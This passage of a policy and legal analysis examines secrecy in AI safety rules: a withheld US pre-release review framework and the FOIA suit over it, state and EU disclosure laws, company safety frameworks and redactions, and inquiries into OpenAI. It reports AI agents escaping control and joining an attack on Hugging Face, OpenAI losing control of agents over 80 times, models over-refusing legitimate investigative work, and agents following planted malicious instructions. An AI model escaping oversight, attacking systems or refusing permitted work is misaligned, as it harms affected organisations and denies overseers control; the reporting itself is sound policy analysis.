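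Semafor also reported that officials planned a public event to promote the framework, even though the audience would not have been able to read it.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order itself a step in the right direction and welcomed its voluntary character. But he worried that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models for scrutiny.

### The objections from Congress, companies and campaigners

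The five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote on 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They argued mainly that customers will avoid depending on American models if they cannot predict when the government will cut them off, and that some will turn to Chinese models. As evidence, the senators said one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic order. They also noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models refused to help with much of the work.

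The second example concerns the models' refusals rather than government secrecy, although the senators suggest that developers may be making their models overcautious to please officials. A single share price is also weak evidence of a change in demand. The general point about planning is stronger, because Anthropic's customers lost access to both models within hours.

The senators asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The answers to some of these questions would be useful even to a reader who had the framework. The senators asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, how a company can submit evidence or appeal, and how officials record the changes they informally ask developers to make. The framework would not list such informal requests, which could be made by telephone.

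On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the President to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies shape the rules and entrench their position (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In the letter's press release, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, Rocco described the framework as the only federal check on AI models before deployment.

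The signatories would not agree on much else. They include Public Citizen, which usually wants stricter regulation, and Americans for Prosperity, which usually wants less of it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also signed and favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is right without the framework's text. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy itself. In a post that Nolan quoted, it argued that a rulebook meant to stop technology companies from endangering the public does not work if only those companies know what is in it.

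Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies officials did not invite may not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework anyway, so most of them lose little for now. The secrecy harms companies whose next model might be covered, because they have to plan release dates, security and contracts without knowing whether the government will get a month of access before release.

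Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Secrecy and voluntary participation do work against each other. A secret rule can work if the government sends it to everyone who must obey it. When the scheme is also voluntary, those who might join can't find out for themselves what it involves, so it depends on officials guessing correctly whom to invite.

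### *Protect Democracy v. ONCD*

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration launched in July under the same executive order.

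ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September and asked for an injunction. It argued in its complaint that the records became less useful with each new model that passed through the review, because the public could not examine the rules in time. It also pointed out that OpenAI and two independent research groups had published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks, while independent testers could not learn whether the government's review checked for that kind of failure.

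Protect Democracy's proposed court order would have required the agencies to hand over the records by 30 September and to provide a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the exemption the government relies on. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which the D.C. Circuit recognized that requesters cannot argue about documents they have never seen unless the government describes them.

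According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), Protect Democracy agreed to narrow its request in a joint report to the court on 15 September. The group now sought the text of the framework, the records that gave companies the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records identifying the legal authority for both programmes.

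On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, not even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal as coming "despite" the September agreement. The index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, covers the following:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
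|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified national security information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that the government could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit.

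The refusal was complete, but the index still shows that the framework is seven pages long and has a title and a date. The first message naming trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework and one day before Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group. Officials were therefore deciding who could use new models before they had finished writing down how to make those decisions. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

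To explain its legal authority, the government pointed to the draft executive order, which includes a discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel. That draft dates from May, so it cannot explain how officials justified what they did in June. The government may think a voluntary programme needs no special authority, but it could say so without revealing secrets.

By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions. The delay already matters because the refusal came 12 weeks after the request, and developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. Such a wait is not unusual for the federal government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took 171 days on average to complete a simple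 request.

### The working-law doctrine and Exemption 5

The law initially favours the requester in a FOIA lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, judges decide afresh whether the agency may withhold a record, the agency must justify its refusal, and courts read the exemptions narrowly.

Exemption 5 mainly protects officials' freedom to discuss policy frankly before they decide on it. Officials who expect every draft to be published may not write candidly. That concern no longer justifies secrecy once they settle on a policy and start applying it. Under the working-law doctrine, an agency therefore cannot use Exemption 5 to withhold the rules it actually follows.

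The Supreme Court set out the idea in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears wanted internal memoranda in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board decided whether to bring cases against employers and unions. The Court ordered the board to release memoranda that declined to bring a case, because they ended the matter and showed how the board's lawyers interpreted the law. It let the board withhold memoranda that approved a case, because the dispute was only beginning. The justices found that FOIA reflects a "strong congressional aversion" to secret agency law.

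The doctrine fits the framework well. The White House has said that the document is complete, officials have briefed companies on it, and companies have reportedly agreed to it. The government could reply that the framework is voluntary and so is not law, but FOIA requires agencies to make available the statements of policy they have adopted as well as binding rules. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar defence. The department described its lawyers' memoranda to auditors as mere advice, but the auditors routinely followed them, and the court treated them as working law.

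A 2014 decision of the same court, *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice*, helps the government more. The judges let the government withhold an Office of Legal Counsel opinion about FBI access to telephone records because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its policy. To use that argument here, the government would have to claim that no agency has adopted the framework, which would be awkward because it has been discussing the next steps with the industry.

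Exemption 5 also covers only communications within or between agencies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to papers that Native American tribes had exchanged with the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a water dispute. AI developers also have their own interests, but whether this defeats the claim may depend on whether they received the 31 July text or only heard a summary of it.

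The government's best argument under Exemption 5 is the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal trial judge warned against governing by "secret law" and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated widely among agencies. Other judges do not have to follow that decision, but the testing framework is similar in that it is unclassified and officials have shown it to several companies.

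### Why Exemption 1 is harder to overcome

The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage it withholds, so defeating Exemption 5 alone would not release the framework. The working-law doctrine does not apply to Exemption 1, so a classified rule stays secret even if it has full legal force, as with many surveillance court opinions.

To rely on Exemption 1, the government must show that an executive order on classification allows the secrecy and that officials properly classified the information. Judges give substantial weight to officials' predictions of harm and usually accept them if they are logical and plausible. In its letter, ONCD says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", a prediction that a judge without experience in cyber operations will hesitate to reject.

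The fact that officials treated the framework as unclassified in August helps Protect Democracy less than it might seem. The remark that it was unclassified came from an unnamed official, and courts normally require an official, documented disclosure of the specific information before they find that the government has given up its secrecy. Briefing companies in confidence does not make a text public. Officials may also have classified the document later. President Obama's 2009 classification order allows this even after a FOIA request, if senior officials are involved and the information has not been officially released.

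Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it "does not seek classified information", because it understood the framework to be unclassified. If the classification is valid, the government can also argue that the text falls outside what the group said it was seeking.

A judge can still test the claim by asking when officials classified the framework, who did it, and whether every company representative at the August briefing had a security clearance. FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A judge could read the seven pages in private in an afternoon, and would probably find some sentences that officials could release without endangering the country, such as any that quote the public executive order.

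The claim under Exemption 3 looks weaker. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. A framework written by officials does not obviously qualify. Exemption 4 is a more plausible basis for withholding the trusted partners' names, because the government says they come from developers' confidential customer lists. But the government partly decides who gets early access to a powerful model, so the names are not purely a company's commercial information.

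The doctrine is therefore of little help to the requester with either document. It fits the framework, but the government also claims Exemption 1 for that document. The government claims only Exemption 5 for the draft executive order, but that exemption is meant to protect drafts.

### Public test results and proposals in Congress

Publishing the framework would not reveal how any model scored, and the government has published such results before. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Readers could understand that result, and competing researchers could challenge it,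 without seeing every test question.

Executive Order 14409 instead gives the key decision to the director of the NSA, and it does not require anyone to publish a score. The order mentions the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which CAISI is part of, only as a body to consult through the Commerce Department. In their letter, the senators asked what part CAISI would play in deciding which models to restrict. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

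The FRONTIER Act is one of three major proposals in Congress that the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
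- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others.

Any of these proposals would probably give the public more access to the rules, because the new regulator would have the usual duty to publish general rules. But the security exceptions would still apply, and the regulator could keep its detailed tests classified. The MONITOR Act would add a formal decision on each model, so a rejected developer could challenge the decision and the public would know that a released model had passed. Evaluators working inside a company, as under the SAFE AI Act, would learn far more than outsiders could from any published rule, but the public would benefit directly only if the evaluators could report what they found. Lawsuits under the same act might reveal some of this information,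 because courts can order a developer to hand over its records to people its models have harmed.

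## Company safety frameworks with parts withheld

The public cannot read any of the federal testing framework, but developers publish their own safety frameworks and leave out only some passages or details. Until 2026 these frameworks were ordinary company policy, which a company could drop when it became inconvenient. California now penalises large developers that break their frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU uses the same kind of document to judge whether a developer complies with its AI Act.

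### How SB 53 turns a company document into a duty

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, has required large developers to cover ten subjects in their frameworks. These include how they set capability thresholds, which safeguards they apply when a model reaches one, how they use outside assessors, how they protect unreleased model weights, and how they manage risks from models that only their own staff use. The law sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. In the earlier example of a release rule, the developer chooses the threshold T, the test D and the safeguards S, and California holds it to those choices.

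The developer must review the framework at least once a year but can change it sooner, and it has 30 days to publish a material change. A company could therefore raise T on 1 March, release a model under the new limit on 2 March and publish the amended framework on 30 March. For those four weeks, the published framework would contain a limit that no longer applied. An alert reader might still notice the change, because the risk summaries due by 2 March must also cover the other steps the company took to follow its framework.

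SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers from making them about their compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The $1 million maximum penalty also applies to misleading statements and missing documents, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

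### What a developer may leave out in California

A redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the interests listed in the law, such as trade secrets or public safety, or to comply with another state or federal law. This test is strict as written, but the developer applies it to its own document without needing anyone's approval. The developer keeps the full text and does not have to send it to the state, so an investigator has to know enough to ask for it.

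Trade secrecy is probably the broadest ground for withholding parts of a framework. California generally protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. A test method that took months to develop could qualify even if publishing it would not endanger anyone.

The description that must accompany a redaction serves a similar purpose to a Vaughn index. But a FOIA requester can ask a judge to decide whether the government's reasons for withholding information are valid, while someone who thinks a developer has redacted too much can only complain to the Attorney General, who may choose not to sue.

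A redacted passage probably still binds the developer. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks and separately lets them redact the published versions, and nothing in that wording exempts the redacted passages. If a developer redacted the sentence that sets T, the Attorney General could obtain the full text and sue the developer for releasing a model above T. The public would learn the rule only if the lawsuit revealed it.

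A developer that wants to keep its options open gains more from writing a vague framework than from redacting a detailed one. Writing less lets it avoid these duties, because it has to justify the passages it removes but not details it never wrote down. A framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards has no redactions, and there is no fuller version for an investigator to find.

Before SB 53 took effect, researchers had already found many gaps of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The study scored the companies' written commitments, so a low score could mean that a company does little or discloses little.

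Some reports go to the state but not to the public. The state's Office of Emergency Services automatically receives only summaries of a developer's risk assessments for internally used models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. From 2027, the office is due to publish an annual report on these incidents in anonymous, aggregated form, so readers should be able to learn roughly how often incidents occur but not which companies had them.

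### New York from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, which bring the Act close to SB 53, on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone in early December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advised companies to use the delay to prepare for the Act's transparency duties.

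New York's RAISE Act will apply to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may redact the published text on much the same terms. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that rule, so New York, like California, will mostly judge developers by whether they follow their own frameworks.

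New York will differ from California in ways that matter for withheld text. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers will have to file disclosures as well as publish documents. The state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will have broad power to make and enforce rules, while California's Attorney General can only enforce what the legislature wrote. The department might, for instance, specify how much detail developers must give when they describe a redaction. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and the penalty for a repeated violation can be up to $3 million.

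### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives providers one way to show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way. Much of the code would have been familiar to the signatories. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched the code's safety and security measures with what companies already did.

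The code sets very different disclosure rules for the regulator and the public. A signatory gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, its full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. It also provides a report on each covered model, usually by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It may redact the model report only if national security law requires it to. The Commission must keep trade secrets and other confidential information to itself.

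The public receives only summaries, and only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The signatory can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary of a model report if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer.

The AI Office can therefore read the text without opening an investigation, which California's Attorney General cannot. But the public may be worse off, because a summary can leave out a whole subject without readers knowing, whereas a Californian redaction shows them where something is missing.

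The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. To fine a developer that broke a promise in its framework, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, because the code is voluntary. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading information in answer to a formal request.

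### What three developers publish and withhold

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework under the EU code. It has no marked redactions.

Even so, the framework leaves out much of what an outsider would need to check a decision. It sorts cyber, biological and chemical capabilities into three tiers, described in words. For example, a model reaches the second biological and chemical tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests with "pre-determined" scores that suggest the model may have reached a new tier, but the framework does not give the scores or identify the tests. In terms of the earlier example, readers know what danger T is supposed to detect, but they know neither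 T nor D. OpenAI also makes its final decision by "holistic judgment", so even someone who had the scores could not be sure of the result.

OpenAI explains one gap in the framework by saying that it cannot fully study the risk of nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary information is secret. It gives no similar reason for leaving out the test scores.

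Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) designates the company's Frontier Compliance Framework as its document for complying with SB 53 and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Under that policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the measures against them.

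This division affects what the state can enforce. SB 53's redaction rules apply to documents a developer publishes to comply with the law, so they probably do not cover a Risk Report unless Anthropic also uses it to comply. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies either way.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has sections on redactions and external review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that outside review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic therefore helps decide whether anyone outside the company will check its redactions.

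In April 2026, Anthropic reduced that control somewhat by authorising its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, to request an external review and approve the reviewers. The Next Web's article on a later Risk Report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, noted that the trust had not yet requested a review.

The same article describes how Anthropic rewrote one of its thresholds. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" people seeking to make novel weapons. The new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give people seeking to make such weapons significant uplift, which sounds very much like the old threshold, but concluded that the models do not meet the new one. The company may have good reasons for the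 change, but critics could question it only because both versions were public. If Anthropic had redacted the threshold, outsiders would have known only that its models did not cross it.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, describes its capability levels in words, as OpenAI does with its tiers. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed a stricter security standard covering insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But it found the new governance section thin and argued that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement. In earlier versions, Google said it aimed to inform government authorities if a model posed a serious, unresolved risk to public safety. Such an aim leaves the company to decide whether the risk is serious and what to tell officials.

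| Developer | How it withholds detail | Who outside the company sees more | Who controls changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Publishes a summary without test scores | The EU's AI Office | Executives and the legal department; two boards oversee material changes |
| Anthropic | Redacts passages of its Risk Reports | The AI Office; reviewers whom Anthropic gives access | The company; its trust can approve outside reviewers |
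| Google DeepMind | Describes capability levels only in general terms | The AI Office | The company |

The AI Office appears in every row because all three companies signed the code, which entitles the office to their full frameworks. None of the three needs an outsider's permission to change its rules. OpenAI presents material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but its framework does not state that either must approve them.

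### A redacted appendix

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first under the current policy, has a whole appendix redacted. The table of contents lists appendix 7.6, on two of the company's protection levels, then "7.7 [Appendix redacted]", then 7.8, on the security of model weights.

Readers can infer that Anthropic wrote an appendix it considered too sensitive even to name in public. It kept the number, so readers can search the rest of the report for references to 7.7 and compare the list of appendices with those in later reports. The appendices on either side concern protection, so 7.7 may too, but this is only a guess because other nearby appendices list the company's models. The placeholder and the next appendix both start on page 100, which shows that the placeholder is short but not how long the original was.

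The entry does not show whether the appendix contains a rule, a test result or a description of a safeguard, so readers can't tell whether reading it would help them check Anthropic's promises. Still, if Anthropic had deleted the appendix and renumbered the rest, nobody outside the company would have known to ask about it.

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw more than the public did when it reviewed the report's section on AI systems that automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement where its conclusions depend on evidence the public could not see, but METR tried to indicate where that was the case.

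The company also redacted an incident from the later Risk Report that The Next Web examined. The article treats the redaction and the lack of an external review as unresolved. Without the details of the incident, readers can know exactly which safeguards the company promised but not how they failed.

### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own rules

The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI several times of breaking SB 53. The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, before OpenAI had published its current legal framework. The group based its case on OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

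GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cyber capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model.

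OpenAI may have always meant the rule this way. However, a company that can explain what an ambiguous rule means on the day it releases a model has a large advantage over anyone trying to hold it to that rule. SB 53 limits this advantage a little, because its good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not breaches of a framework. A company that honestly misread its own rules could still be liable.

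The Midas Project made a broader complaint in September, which the Hugging Face break-in in July had made timely. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. OpenAI's framework sets out tiers for cyber, biological and chemical, and loss-of-control risks, but the company had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control.

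OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet specific regulations.

The complaint about missing tiers is weaker than it appears, because OpenAI does not expressly promise in the framework to publish a tier for every model and could have assigned tiers privately. It commits to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to reviewing them when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

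The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to explain. The framework lists loss of control among the risks that OpenAI currently estimates before release, and SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed this risk, and if it didn't assess it, it is hard to see how it followed its framework. OpenAI might answer that other parts of its safety reports cover this risk, which a court could check by comparing them with the company's internal records. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, the penalty would be at most $3 million.

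### When a broken promise deceives the public

Consumer protection law could hold developers to their published promises even before states passed AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2020, the FTC accused the video service Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption for its calls while holding keys that could unlock them. Zoom settled and agreed to improve its security.

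An AI developer that advertises a safeguard it does not use could face a similar case. But it usually cannot deceive consumers with a promise it never published, because they never saw it. If a developer privately decides to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons and then skips the test, it may have been reckless, but it has not misled its customers about that promise.

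An unpublished rule can still help prove that a company deceived the public. If a company says it follows strict internal safety rules but its staff routinely ignore them, the public statement is deceptive. The FTC can also act against an unfair practice when the company has made no promise, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

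This gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. SB 53 only partly counters this, because a large developer must address all ten subjects but can choose cautious wording for each.

### The federal inquiries of autumn 2026

At the end of September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating several AI developers, an inquiry it had begun that summer. In mid-October, an FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection law.

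*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. That combination would suit a deception case, because investigators could compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC is using the demands to gather evidence before possible litigation, and they do not mean it has found a violation.

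The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which had announced a week earlier that all AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, although the agency did not name them. Anthropic was pitching to investors that day ahead of its public share sale. It warned them that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. If the FTC is pressing one company harder than others for political reasons, the inquiry would be less effective at enforcing safety promises, because rivals could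 break theirs with less risk.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena in that investigation on 29 September, and said that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

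California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws let him ask for more than SB 53's capped penalties. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the Attorney General wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

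Bonta's case relies on both public promises and internal rules. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

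He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents. It told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. SB 53 would not necessarily have required OpenAI to keep that information, because its five-year rule covers only the parts withheld from published documents.

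OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. Those reports may be accurate, but OpenAI decided which incidents to describe in detail, so they do not resolve the complaint about the subpoenas.

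## Which parts of an AI risk rule can be withheld on security grounds

People who want to withhold part of an AI risk rule usually argue that an attacker could use it, that a developer could use it to cheat on the test, or that a competitor could profit from it. Trade secrecy differs from the other grounds on which California lets a developer redact its safety framework, because a company can profit from a secret that doesn't improve safety.

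Each of these reasons for secrecy requires hiding the text from different people. To stop attackers, officials have to hide it from almost everyone. To stop cheating, they have to hide it from the developers whose models take the test. A company protecting a commercial secret only has to hide it from its rivals. US officials have gone through their testing framework with leading developers, so they cannot defend its secrecy as a way to prevent cheating.

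The law professor Peter Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* similarly separates an organisation's security motive for secrecy from its competitive motive. Both can apply to the same passage, as when a developer's method for spotting requests about bioweapons might interest attackers as well as rivals. One way to tell whether the security motive is genuine is to ask whether the developer would still withhold the passage if it had no competitors.

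The example rule bars a developer from releasing a model that scores above T on test D unless safeguards S are in place. Its parts differ widely in what they would give away:

| Part | What an attacker gains from reading it | How a developer could exploit it | What the public loses if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Nothing | It could not | Any chance to ask about the rest |
| Scope | Almost nothing | Keep a model just outside the definition | Knowing which models anyone has to test |
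| Duty, including S | Nothing from a general description; a way past S from its exact settings | Do the minimum | Knowing what the developer must do |
| Threshold T | A rough idea of what officials consider dangerous | Aim just below it | Judging how much risk officials accept |
| Test method | Little | Prepare the model for the test conditions | Judging whether the test is any good |
| Test questions D | Possibly, dangerous knowledge | Train the model on the exact questions | Checking the questions for mistakes |
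| Results | Which model to use, and which safeguards failed | It already knows its own | Knowing whether the developer complied |

Security does not justify hiding the rule's existence, its scope or the general duty it imposes. A developer can exploit a published scope by training a model with slightly less computing power than the limit, but it also needs to know the scope to comply. It is harder to decide whether the other parts can be withheld.

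### Kerckhoffs's principle and Bostrom's information hazards

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key, the short piece of information that unlocks a particular set of messages, should need to stay secret.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains that modern encryption follows this principle. Anyone can read the RSA algorithm, which protects many messages on the internet, and experts have tried to break it since its invention. Their failure gives users a reason to trust it. Each user keeps a separate private key, so someone who steals Bob's key can read Bob's messages but not Alice's.

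In the example rule, the test method corresponds to the algorithm and the questions to the key. Outside experts can look for flaws in a published method, and examiners can replace questions that leak. If a test works only while its method is secret, one departing employee can ruin the test by revealing how it works. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier similarly warned virologists debating whether to publish risky research that security based on secrecy is "inherently fragile".

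The analogy to a key does not hold for dangerous questions. Replacing a stolen key makes it useless, but leaked instructions for growing a virus remain dangerous even after examiners write a new test.

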